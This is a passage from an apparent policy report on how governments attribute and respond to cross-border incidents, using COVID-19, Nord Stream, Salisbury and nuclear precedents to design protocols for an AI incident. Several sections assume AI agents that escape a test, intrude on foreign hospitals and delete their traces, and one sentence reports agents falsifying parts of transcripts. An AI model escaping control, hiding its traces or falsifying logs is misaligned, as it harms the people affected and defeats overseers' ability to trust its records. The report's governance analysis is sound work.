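On 14 April 2020 President Donald Trump halted US payments to the WHO, worth $400 million to $500 million a year (Associated Press, *Trump halts WHO funding and says it failed ‘basic duty’*, 2020). The White House accused the WHO of opposing travel restrictions and of repeating Chinese assurances that the virus did not spread between people. It also complained that the WHO had no way to ensure that members shared their data. This last complaint was largely true, but halting the payments gave the WHO no new power over China and weakened American influence in the organisation that would have to ask China for records.

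### Australia's call for an inquiry

On 19 April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins and spread of COVID-19. Ferguson and Lim's *Economic Power and Vulnerability in Sino-Australian Relations* describes China's response. China's ambassador called the proposal "dangerous" and questioned whether Chinese people would keep buying Australian wine and beef. On 12 May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs, and on 18 May it announced tariffs of 80.5% on Australian barley. China had been buying about half of Australia's barley exports. It opened investigations into Australian wine in August, and traders later reported informal bans on coal and cotton.

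China denied that any of this was punishment, and the call for an inquiry was probably not the only cause. The barley investigation had begun in 2018 and had reached its time limit. Some of the abattoirs had broken labelling rules before, and one belonged to a Chinese company. Regaud (2021), in *China's policy of economic coercion against Australia*, regards the call as "undoubtedly" the final trigger, but also points to a list of 14 grievances that the Chinese embassy published in November 2020, including Australia's criticism of China over Hong Kong and its rejection of Chinese investments. Relations had already soured in 2018, when Australia excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. The call for an inquiry seems to have turned an existing quarrel into a trade dispute.

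The restrictions affected about A$20 billion of Australian exports, according to the Australian Government's *Live rock lobster exports to China set to restart* (2024), and China lifted the last of them at the end of 2024. Australia did not withdraw its call. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Hidden Lessons from China’s Coercion Campaign against Australia* describes a consensus that the cost to the whole economy was marginal, but warns that losses in parts of the country can be heavier than national figures show.

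A coalition should worry about how unevenly those losses fell. Every country would have benefited from knowing where the virus came from, but Australia's farmers and winemakers paid for its proposal. Regaud points out that Australia's allies could even profit, since China turned to other suppliers. In the earlier sanctions example, the government that speaks first has a larger c, the loss from accusing an innocent party, than those that join later. Each ally may therefore prefer that another ask for the records.

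### The inquiry that China accepted

On 18 May 2020, the day China announced the barley tariffs, President Xi Jinping told the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, that he supported a comprehensive review once the pandemic was under control. The next day the Assembly adopted a resolution by consensus. More than 130 countries had co-sponsored it, according to PAHO's *Historic health assembly ends with global commitment to COVID-19 response* (2020), and Devex confirms that China supported it.

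The resolution asked for an impartial evaluation of the international response, including the WHO's performance. The Australian Government's *World Health Assembly resolution on COVID-19* says it also contained a clear mandate to identify the source of the virus and how it reached humans. So within a month of denouncing Australia's proposal, China accepted an inquiry that covered much of the same ground. The European Union had led the drafting, the text did not single out any country, and the evaluation was to begin at "the earliest appropriate moment". A refusal would have isolated China from most of the world. In the formula, the drafters had lowered L and raised v.

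But China gave up little by agreeing. The resolution set no date and gave nobody the right to enter a laboratory or copy its files, so investigators still had to negotiate for every record.

### Why the virus's origin is still open

A joint team of international and Chinese experts worked in China in January and February 2021, and its March report rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied, "I do not believe that this assessment was extensive enough" (Fortune, 2021). He asked for more timely and comprehensive data in future studies.

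On 30 March, 14 governments complained that the experts had arrived late and lacked complete, original data and samples. The United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia all signed the statement, which the UK government published as *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*. France, Germany and Italy did not, so the G7 again had no common text, this time on evidence.

The WHO then proposed a second phase that would look further into the laboratory theory, and China rejected it on 22 July 2021. Zeng Yixin, the deputy head of China's National Health Commission, said he was "rather taken aback" that the plan included the theory (Moritsugu 2021, *China won't accept WHO's second phase plan to study COVID-19 origins*). The refusal is the clearest sign that an expectation of blame kept investigators from the evidence. China would have found it easier to accept a study that left out the laboratories,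 but such a study could not have settled where the virus came from.

The WHO next turned to a group of 27 independent scientists, whose findings it published in June 2025 as *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, 2025). The group concluded that natural spillover, either from bats or through another animal, is the best-supported explanation. It found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate laboratory manipulation of the virus. It could neither prove nor rule out an accident involving a natural virus, because it lacked health records of laboratory staff in Wuhan and documents on their safety procedures. According to the report, China had also not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or more detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets.

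These gaps count against the two theories to different degrees. Full laboratory records could largely clear the institutes or implicate them, while market records might identify the animal that carried the virus. By withholding both, China also gave up evidence that might have helped its case. It may have feared what the records would show, or it may have been protecting officials and its authority at home, and outsiders can't tell which.

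The accusing governments also withheld evidence. The group had asked the United States and Germany for the information behind their governments' reports but had not received everything it needed. According to Health Policy Watch, the missing intelligence reports from these two countries also hampered work on the laboratory theory. Not all of the experts supported the result. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked the WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth member, Carlos Morel, resigned two weeks before publication.

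Governments have since moved further apart. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic. In January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO. The US health department's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026) attributes the decision to the organisation's handling of the pandemic and its lack of reform and independence. It also faults the WHO for rejecting the idea that scientists had created the virus while China was withholding sequences and laboratory information. But the advisory group had itself criticised the missing data and had promised to reconsider the idea if new evidence appeared. Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that the argument revived in July 2026 with the release of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, formerly the leading US infectious disease official. These diaries are unlikely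 to substitute for records from Wuhan.

Foreign accusations probably did not cause China's early secrecy. The G7 ministers already had complaints about missing information by the time they quarrelled over the virus's name in March 2020. The accusations may have hardened China's position later, but China might also have refused a completely friendly request to open its laboratories.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

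An earlier accident shows how long a government can maintain a denial, and how outsiders can still disprove it. Anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock, killed at least 66 people in an outbreak that began in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980.

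The Soviet Union was party to a treaty that banned biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have exposed a secret weapons programme, which was far worse for the government than a safety failure. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story to scientists in the United States, some of whom found it plausible.

In May 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. He had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region when it happened. His admission mostly damaged the Soviet government, which no longer existed.

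The American biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find out whether the physical evidence agreed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team also interviewed relatives and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979, shortly before people fell ill, and bad meat would not have caused deaths along the wind's path.

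The team relied mostly on evidence that the security service had missed or never thought to hide. Investigators of an AI incident would look for similar evidence at cloud companies and on the victims' machines.

### Who can open an AI company's files

Those outside copies may show which servers the agents used and what they stole. Investigators would usually need the developer's transcripts and internal messages to find out whether someone ordered the intrusion. They may also need the model's weights (its trained parameters) to check whether the model would act the same way again.

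Either the company or its government can refuse to disclose the records. The company may fear lawsuits, or that competitors will learn how it trains its models. The government may worry that transcripts would reveal unfixed software flaws the model discovered, or that test results would show how well the country's best models can hack. It may also object to sharing the weights, because anyone who obtained them could run the model. If the company and the government each independently had a 70% chance of agreeing to disclosure, investigators would receive the records only 49% of the time.

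Both therefore have strong reasons to refuse even after an innocent accident, so AI is closer to the example where silence raised the probability of fault only from 0.3 to 0.35. Refusing a narrower request would be more informative. A government has an obvious excuse for withholding its best model's weights, but it would find it harder to explain why nobody may see the commands that one test account sent to a foreign hospital on a particular night.

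### Disclosure with and without legal protection

Consider a company that has discovered its agents caused an incident, before anyone else knows. If the public learns of it, the company will lose L through fines, damages and lost customers. If it stays silent, outsiders will discover the truth with probability d, and the company will then pay an extra penalty F for hiding it. A law may also protect companies that come forward, for example by waiving fines worth P. Looking only at money, the company should disclose if

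d > (L − P) / (L + F)

The table takes L as $10 million and shows how likely discovery must be before disclosure pays.

| | No penalty for hiding | $10 million penalty for hiding |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Never pays | Above 50% |
| $6 million of protection | Above 40% | Above 20% |

In this example, protection has a slightly larger effect than the penalty, and the two together have a much larger effect than either alone. The penalty works only if outsiders have some chance of finding out. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, when Hugging Face already had clues pointing to OpenAI. A company whose agents had deleted their traces on a foreign server would face a much smaller chance of being found out (d).

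American aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes. Since the 1970s they have been able to send confidential reports of unsafe events to a system run by NASA, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection excludes crimes and accidents, so it is best suited to near misses. Legislators could offer AI companies similar terms for reporting a test in which agents escaped but did no harm, though they would find it harder to forgive an intrusion that had shut down hospitals.

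Protection may also make companies careless, because it reduces what an accident costs them. A law can limit this problem by waiving fines for companies that report promptly while still requiring them to compensate victims. In the example, protection covers $6 million of the loss and the company pays the other $4 million.

A national law would not be enough for an incident that crosses borders. If an American company reports an accident in return for a waiver of US fines, a German hospital can still sue it in Germany, and foreign governments can still accuse the United States. Governments might promise each other not to treat prompt disclosure as an admission of state responsibility, and not to impose sanctions over an accident that the home state helps to repair. But a state that had attacked deliberately would then have a reason to call its attack an accident. The promise would therefore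 have to depend on records that other governments could check, and those records may contain secrets. A state may also agree to an inquiry and still withhold its records, as China did when it accepted a politely worded inquiry into COVID-19 but did not share its laboratory records.

### Where the comparison with a virus fails

Digital evidence is much easier to preserve than a live animal market. The authorities in Wuhan closed and disinfected the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, and nobody can now test the animals sold there in December 2019. An AI company can copy its logs exactly and leave a sealed copy with someone else the same day. It can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Other governments could later check that the logs were the ones the company had sealed, without having read them in the meantime. However, a hash can't prove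 that the original was complete or true, and agents may have falsified parts of it, as METR found in some of OpenAI's transcripts.

Digital evidence is also easier to destroy than biological evidence. A virus leaves descendants in its patients, so even if a government hides the early samples, scientists around the world can compare later genomes to reconstruct part of its history. An AI agent that stops running may leave no such trail. An employee can delete its transcripts in seconds, and might need only a little longer to change a log so that an accident looks like an outside attack. Many systems also erase old logs automatically to save space, so a missing record would be weak evidence of a cover-up unless somebody had already told the company to keep it.

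On the other hand, a company that still has the exact model and test set-up can run the test again, whereas investigators of a pandemic can't rerun its first weeks. The agents may not repeat every step, but a hundred runs would show whether they break out rarely or often. To repeat the test, the company must keep an unchanged copy of the original version before it repairs or retires the model, and make sure that the second test can't reach the internet.

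The most dangerous difference from COVID-19 may be how soon other countries need the suspected party's evidence. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies elsewhere could design vaccines from it without knowing where the virus came from. After a loss of control over an AI system, other countries might need the developer's records to learn where copies are running and which credentials they hold, so withholding those records for even a day could let the system spread. It would make sense to ask first for those details and a promise to preserve everything else, and to leave the argument over who may read the full transcripts until the copies have stopped.

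## When allies weigh the same evidence differently

A coalition can divide even when the suspect has no veto and investigators have most of the records. Allies sometimes can't share their intelligence with each other, and a suspect may be able to hurt one ally far more than another. Allies' courts and cabinets also require different degrees of proof, and some governments may be glad the attack happened. Most of these problems arose after someone blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, and the allies' disagreement grew once Germany identified suspects.

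### Three inquiries into the Nord Stream explosions

The two Nord Stream pipelines, with two lines each, ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. On 26 September 2022, bombs tore open three of the four lines near the Danish island of Bornholm. Neither pipeline was delivering gas, because Russia had cut off supplies through Nord Stream 1 a few weeks earlier and Germany had never allowed Nord Stream 2 to open. But Nord Stream 1 had carried about half of Germany's annual gas supply. NV's *Croatian court cancels extradition of Ukrainian Zhuravlov* (2026) recounts that Poland and Ukraine accused Russia, while Russia blamed "the Anglo-Saxons".

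The bombs went off in the economic zones of Denmark and Sweden but outside their territorial waters. On 30 September the justice ministers of Denmark, Germany and Sweden announced a joint investigation team, according to OSW (2022), a Polish research institute. Two weeks later Mats Ljungqvist, the Swedish prosecutor, said Sweden had rejected a formal team. According to Euronews (2022), his reason was that the legal agreements behind such a team would have obliged Sweden to share information it kept confidential for national security. The three countries went on cooperating, but each ran its own inquiry and decided what to share.

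As far as anyone knows, Sweden did not distrust its neighbours' motives. A navy might withhold records of ship movements simply because they could reveal where its sensors are and what they can detect. An intelligence service that had been watching an AI agent's servers before an attack would have the same reason to withhold its records.

In March 2023 Russia asked the UN Security Council for an international commission to identify the perpetrators, sponsors and organisers of the sabotage. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Draft Resolution Establishing Commission to Investigate Sabotage* records three votes in favour (Brazil, China and Russia), none against and 12 abstentions. The draft failed for lack of support, without a veto. Most of the abstaining members wanted the national inquiries to finish first. Britain and France added that they doubted Russia's interest in an impartial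 inquiry because it had already announced who was guilty.

Some abstaining members were less comfortable. The United Arab Emirates wanted a deadline for the national inquiries, and Ghana wanted the investigators to keep Russia informed. Gabon's ambassador said that nobody accepts the same argument for waiting when the country concerned is African. Russia also warned, correctly, that the national inquiries could last for years.

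Sweden closed its inquiry in February 2024. The Swedish prosecution service's statement, *The prosecutor closes the Swedish investigation concerning gross sabotage against Nord Stream* (Åklagarmyndigheten), says that the authorities had a clear view of what had happened, but nothing pointed to Swedish involvement and Swedish courts probably had no jurisdiction. Ljungqvist, the prosecutor, had given Germany material to use as evidence, and he refused to discuss suspects. Later that month, Copenhagen Police (2024) closed the Danish inquiry because there were insufficient grounds for a criminal case in Denmark, although they had concluded that the incident was "deliberate sabotage", according to the South China Morning Post.

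Sweden and Denmark did not contradict the German investigators by closing their cases, since each country had asked whether its own courts had a case. However, with two cases closed and some information kept secret, other governments could not tell whether Sweden and Denmark agreed with Germany about the culprit. Three separate inquiries could have given the coalition an independent check on the evidence, but only one published a detailed account.

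### The German case and Poland's refusal

German investigators came to suspect seven Ukrainians. Italian police arrested one of them, the army officer Serhii Kuznietsov, in August 2025. BGH's *StB 60/25* (2025), a decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice to keep him in custody, describes the evidence. A middleman had chartered a yacht, the Andromeda, and insisted that it have no transponder to broadcast its position. The crew kept no log and showed forged Bulgarian identity cards to Polish border guards. In January 2023 investigators found traces on board of the same two military explosives that they had found on metal from the pipelines. A minibus had driven several of the crew back to Ukraine, and an expert was almost certain that the photograph in one passenger's false passport showed Kuznietsov.

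The court thought it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the attack, citing the type of explosive, the official documents with false names, the skill of the crew and the political motive. In July 2026 prosecutors went further and charged Kuznietsov with acting "on the orders of state authorities in Ukraine" (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). Kuznietsov denies taking part, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy denies that Ukraine was involved.

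Some of this evidence came from Poland. Its border guards had recorded the false passport, and prosecutors in Gdańsk had sent Germany photographs that included Kuznietsov's. But when Polish police arrested another suspect, the diver Volodymyr Zhuravlov, a Warsaw judge refused on 17 October 2025 to hand him over to Germany.

The judge, Dariusz Łubowski, held that even if the allegations were true, Zhuravlov had committed no crime. He did not say that the Germans had accused the wrong man. *When Just War Meets the European Arrest Warrant* (Bárd, 2025) explains that a court deciding on a European arrest warrant does not decide guilt. Two months later, the German court reached the opposite conclusion on nearly every legal point when it ruled on Kuznietsov's detention.

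| Question | Warsaw court | German Federal Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Were the pipelines a lawful target in war? | Yes, because gas sales paid for Russia's war | No, because they directly served civilian purposes, even if Russia spent the income on its military |
| Can a person who acted for a state stand trial? | No, only the state is responsible | Yes, because immunity does not cover covert violence that infringes another state's sovereignty |
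| Does Germany have jurisdiction? | No, because the explosions happened in international waters | Yes, because the pipelines ended in Germany and stopped working there |

Łubowski mocked the idea that chartering a yacht in Germany could give German courts jurisdiction. On that logic, he said, a bank robbery in Dresden would have taken place in Leipzig if the robbers had rented their car there. His argument about immunity is more troubling for investigators. Evidence that Ukraine had ordered the attack would normally strengthen a finding against its agents, but the Warsaw court treated it as a reason to release one of them.

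The Polish government agreed with the ruling. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Europe's problem was not that someone had blown up Nord Stream 2 "but that it was built" (Ciobanu 2025, *Polish court blocks extradition and frees Ukrainian*). Poland had opposed the pipelines for years because they increased Europe's dependence on Russian gas. In the earlier threshold model, Poland's b, its gain from acting against the guilty party, was negative, so it would not have joined at any probability of guilt.

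Courts in Italy and Croatia have reached different results. Italy's highest court overturned, on procedural grounds, a first order to surrender Kuznietsov, then approved a second, and he arrived in Germany in November 2025 (Wahl, 2026, *Extradition for Nord Stream Pipeline Blast*). Croatian police arrested Zhuravlov again in August 2026. A court there approved his extradition in September, but an appeal court cancelled that decision on 23 November, according to a law firm quoted by NV. The appeal judges wanted Germany to explain how its two warrants were related and which crime it meant to prosecute.

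### The trial in Hamburg

Kuznietsov's trial began in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. His lawyers asked the court to stop it because Ukrainian secrecy law forbids him, as a serving soldier, to speak in his own defence. ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026) reports that the judges refused, reasoning that a foreign country's conditions of service do not limit anyone's freedom to testify in Germany. The court had planned hearings until the end of January 2027, but the pro-Kremlin newspaper Izvestia reports that the trial will now run until June and that there is no date for a verdict.

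The pipelines' Russian-controlled operator is demanding damages from Kuznietsov in the same trial. Its prospects are poor, but *Nord-Stream-Vertreter erhielten Einblick in sensible Akten* (Stöber, 2026) reports that its representatives have gained access to sensitive investigation files. It is unclear whether the files include any Swedish material. Still, Sweden's caution in 2022 looks more sensible now, because evidence a government gives to an ally's prosecutors may later reach the ally's opponents through the courts.

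The case has not yet turned Germany against Ukraine. The Federal Chancellor's *Standing firmly by Ukraine’s side* (2026) records that Friedrich Merz called Germany's commitment unshakeable on 25 June, six months after the court's finding about a foreign state and a week before the charges. A verdict may strain that commitment more. Clemens Fischer, an expert in international law quoted in Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026), expects unconditional support to become "very difficult" if the court establishes that the Ukrainian government took part. So far Berlin has left the matter to prosecutors and judges, and its foreign minister said Germany would respect the Polish ruling. This has probably helped keep the dispute from becoming diplomatic.

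### Why so many governments acted after Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. They had come into contact with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed. By the end of the month, more than 20 countries had expelled over 150 Russian officials. The United States expelled 60, Britain 23 and many European governments one or two each.

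The allies had no confession and no named suspects. Britain did not charge two Russians until September. OPCW inspectors confirmed Britain's identification of the poison only on 12 April, after the expulsions, and they did not say who had used it. The British government judged it "highly likely" that Russia was responsible, and on 22 March the leaders of all 28 EU members accepted that judgment and agreed that there was no plausible alternative explanation.

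Prime Minister Theresa May had made this easier on 12 March, when she told Parliament that either the Russian state had carried out the attack or it had lost control of its nerve agent. Both explanations pointed to Russia, so allies could demand an answer without choosing between them. Russia gave none that Britain found credible. Governments could do the same after an AI incident if an attack and an accident would both point to the same state, but not if the intruders had used an open-weight model.

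Britain also shared more intelligence with its partners than usual. The attack fitted a pattern they already knew, which included the murder of the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006.

The chosen response also required little agreement. Expelling diplomats needs no legal attribution, and each government could decide on its own how many to expel. Governments could also predict Russia's likely retaliation, since it usually expels a similar number in return.

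Even so, nine EU members expelled nobody: Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia. Austria cited its neutrality and its wish to keep lines to Moscow open. Several of the others recalled their ambassadors for consultations instead. Turkey, a NATO member, also expelled nobody, and New Zealand said it could find no undeclared Russian intelligence officers to expel. The nine EU governments had endorsed the finding of Russian responsibility only days earlier, so doubts about the evidence can't be the main reason they expelled nobody. Other countries could still act because they didn't need the nine governments' consent.

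### Different wording about the Microsoft Exchange hack

In early 2021 hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, to break into tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft blamed a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored. On 19 July the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and NATO published statements. They had coordinated the timing but made different claims about China's role.

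| Who made the statement | What it said about the hack |
|---|---|
| United States | Hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security carried it out (high confidence) |
| United Kingdom | Hackers backed by the Chinese state were responsible |
| European Union | The hackers operated from Chinese territory, and China should take reasonable steps to stop such activity |
| NATO | Allies such as Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had attributed it to China |

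The EU in effect relied on due diligence, which requires much less proof than a claim that the hackers worked for a ministry. NATO acknowledged its members' accusations without adopting them. None of the statements came with new sanctions over the hack, although US prosecutors announced charges the same day against four Chinese citizens for earlier intrusions.

Unequal evidence may explain some of the difference, since the United States and Britain share more intelligence with each other than with most EU members. Trade probably mattered too. China became the EU's largest trading partner in goods in 2020, and an EU text needed the consent of governments with very different interests in China. All four texts named China, which may have justified their vague wording. But a hospital administrator who read them would not have learned whether the allies believed the Chinese government had ordered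 the intrusion.

### Iraq and the price of a shared mistake

A confident accusation that turns out to be false is a much worse failure than weak wording. In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, Australia and Poland invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles, only some old munitions from before 1991. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

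The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories shows how a mistake can spread through allied services. It came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. German intelligence questioned him and passed on summaries, but gave the Americans almost no direct access. Analysts in Washington treated his story as reliable, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The evidence that several governments seemed to share was one man's account. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraqi weapons before the war.

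France and Germany refused to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their intelligence services also suspected that Iraq had kept some forbidden weapons, so the allies disagreed less about the facts than about whether those facts justified a war. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, had found no stockpiles, and were asking for a few more months. In hindsight, those months would have been well worth taking, and the members that held up the coalition were helping it. A similar delay would be much harder to defend while an AI system was still spreading.

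A mistake on this scale also makes later warnings less persuasive. Suppose an ally puts the probability of a suspect's guilt at 0.3, and then a friendly intelligence service accuses the suspect on secret evidence. If the ally thinks the service accuses 90% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones, the accusation raises the probability to 0.79. If an earlier mistake has led the ally to think the service accuses 30% of innocent suspects, the probability rises only to 0.56. An ally that requires a probability of at least 0.67 would join in the first case and refuse in the second, even if the new evidence is excellent.

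Something like this happened in August 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, a conclusion most experts now accept. The House of Commons still voted 285 to 272 against military action, and Prime Minister David Cameron said that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. In 2018 a spokesman for Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, cited Iraq when questioning the government's evidence on the Salisbury poisoning. In early 2022 France and Germany had doubts about American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, but the warnings proved correct.

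### A known origin and different responses

The images that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced in the winter of 2025–26 make a useful test because their source was known. Users could upload a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children.

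Governments reacted within days, but in different ways. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, France raided the Paris offices of Musk's social network X, and India demanded compliance reports. Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents. California's attorney general told xAI to stop, and some US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal.

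Just Security attributes the outcome to missing channels between governments and calls it a failure of infrastructure rather than political will. The missing channels are probably part of the explanation, but governments also had different laws on speech and online platforms, and different powers over the company. Better channels would not have given Indonesia's regulator the authority to search an office in Paris, or made every image illegal in every country.

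The article also treats all this variety as a failure, which seems too harsh. Malaysia's ban did not obstruct the British investigation, and xAI did change its product under the combined pressure. But no government could make xAI apply the change everywhere, although the company ran the model on its own servers and could have done it at any time. The case is also a limited test of coalitions, because these governments had not tried to agree on a joint response. It does show that governments can be certain about the company, the model and the harm and still respond differently.

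### How much of the division attribution explains

If every government had known the truth from the beginning, support for invading Iraq would have shrunk a great deal, because the war's advocates would have lost their main argument. The Exchange statements might have been more alike, but joint sanctions on China probably still would not have followed. A few more countries might have expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury. Poland would still have refused to extradite Zhuravlov, and the response to Grok would have been the same.

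On this evidence, uncertainty about the facts explains much of the delay but only a small part of the lasting disagreement. The cases are too few and too different to quantify either effect. In one case, uncertainty seems to have helped allies stay united. As long as nobody could name the saboteurs of Nord Stream, Germany and Poland could condemn the attack while supporting Ukraine. Once Germany named its suspects, Poland had to decide whether it wanted them punished.

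The response to an AI incident may depend more on attribution than the responses to Salisbury and Nord Stream did. In RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents, whether players wanted to confront China or ask for its help depended on the suspected origin. Nobody faced that choice in the two earlier cases. If an AI system were still spreading, establishing the cause could settle much of the disagreement about the immediate response, even among allies who would later disagree about punishment.

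## Rules for warning and containment before blame is settled

Allies that would disagree over punishment can still agree in advance on what each will do in the first days of an incident. Governments have written such protocols for nuclear accidents and epidemics, and a related treaty covers damage from falling satellites. For AI, a few places have reporting rules, and there are many proposals.

### What a protocol would contain

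For the intrusions at hospitals and power companies, a protocol might work as follows. A government must send a warning if an AI system has probably helped to disrupt essential services and the same thing could happen in another country. This trigger depends on effects, so the government doesn't need to know whether the intruder was a state, a gang or a runaway test. The warning is due within 24 hours of the government's own agency judging that these conditions are met. It goes to a named office in every member state, staffed day and night, and describes how the intruders got in and which accounts they used. Each member then takes the steps on an agreed list, such as isolating affected networks and ordering companies to keep their logs. Under the protocol, sending a warning or taking a listed step does not count as admitting fault.

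A rule that giving a warning does not increase the sender's liability matters most to a government that suspects one of its own companies. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive already has such a rule for businesses, which must give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. The protection is narrow because it covers only the act of notifying. Victims can still sue over the intrusion itself, and the logs may still show who was at fault.

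A protocol also removes the need for a vote. In the earlier calculation, a coalition of 27 that required unanimity had a 6% chance of acting, even though each member had a 90% chance of being convinced. If each member instead has a 90% chance of carrying out the listed steps on its own, about 24 of the 27 will isolate their networks. The other three leave a gap, but they can't stop the rest from isolating theirs.

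### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

On the morning of 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station. The managers suspected their own reactor and evacuated most of the staff. The source was Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it.

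Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body to which both Cold War blocs belonged. Negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985. The convention applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and keep a contact available at all times. It must also report any known or assumed cause, but it can't delay the warning until the cause is established.

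Japan kept the IAEA informed from the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The convention failed in a less dramatic case in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. Wind patterns pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments for information, but none reported an accident. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, although a large international group of scientists concluded in 2019 that it probably was.

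The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so a government could argue that the release never met the convention's threshold for reporting. The state that knows most about a release also judges whether it is significant enough to report. An AI protocol that used a word like "significant" would give the same discretion to a government whose company had lost track of its agents.

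The IAEA also runs an event scale, introduced in 1990 with the OECD's nuclear agency. It goes from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) treats such a scale as a coordination device, because it lets governments interpret one another's reports without renegotiating terms during a crisis. Fukushima supports this only in part. Japan first rated the accident 4, then 5, and a month after it began, 7. On 15 March, while the official rating was still 4, the head of France's nuclear regulator publicly rated it 6. The two ratings differed even though they used the same scale and nobody disputed where the accident happened or who owned the plant. A coalition should therefore be wary of making containment wait for an agreed severity score.

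### The International Health Regulations

The WHO's International Health Regulations are probably the best model for an incident of unknown origin, because they apply to an outbreak whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate. Gomez and colleagues cite this as a precedent for leaving intent out of their own criteria for AI. The regulations took effect in 2007, and amendments in force since September 2025 have added a higher level of alarm for pandemics.

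The regulations contain a decision instrument, a flow chart that tells officials when to notify the WHO. Four diseases always count, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For everything else officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
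- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A state must notify if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify. If the questions covered "essential services" instead of "public health", the answer to at least the first three would be yes for the hospital and power-company intrusions on the first day, before anyone had identified a suspect.

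States have often reported outbreaks as required and then suffered for it. After Mexico and the United States reported a new influenza virus in April 2009, several countries stopped flights from Mexico, and China quarantined dozens of Mexican travellers, including people with no symptoms. About 20 countries restricted pork imports, although pork doesn't transmit the virus. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its good laboratories. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa reported it.

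WHO staff learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice that Wuhan's health commission had put online, not from a formal notification. The International Health Regulations let the WHO follow up unofficial reports, and they require the state concerned to give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO asked China about the outbreak on 1 January, and China answered on 3 January. On 30 January, a week after its advisers had split on whether to do so, the WHO declared an international emergency. This was the highest alarm it then had, but most governments did little for another month.

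That last delay had nothing to do with secrecy or with the virus's origin. The regulations oblige states to warn, but the WHO's advice on how to respond isn't binding. An AI system might spread in hours, so a protocol that covered only information sharing would leave out the response, which is more urgent.

### Cosmos 954

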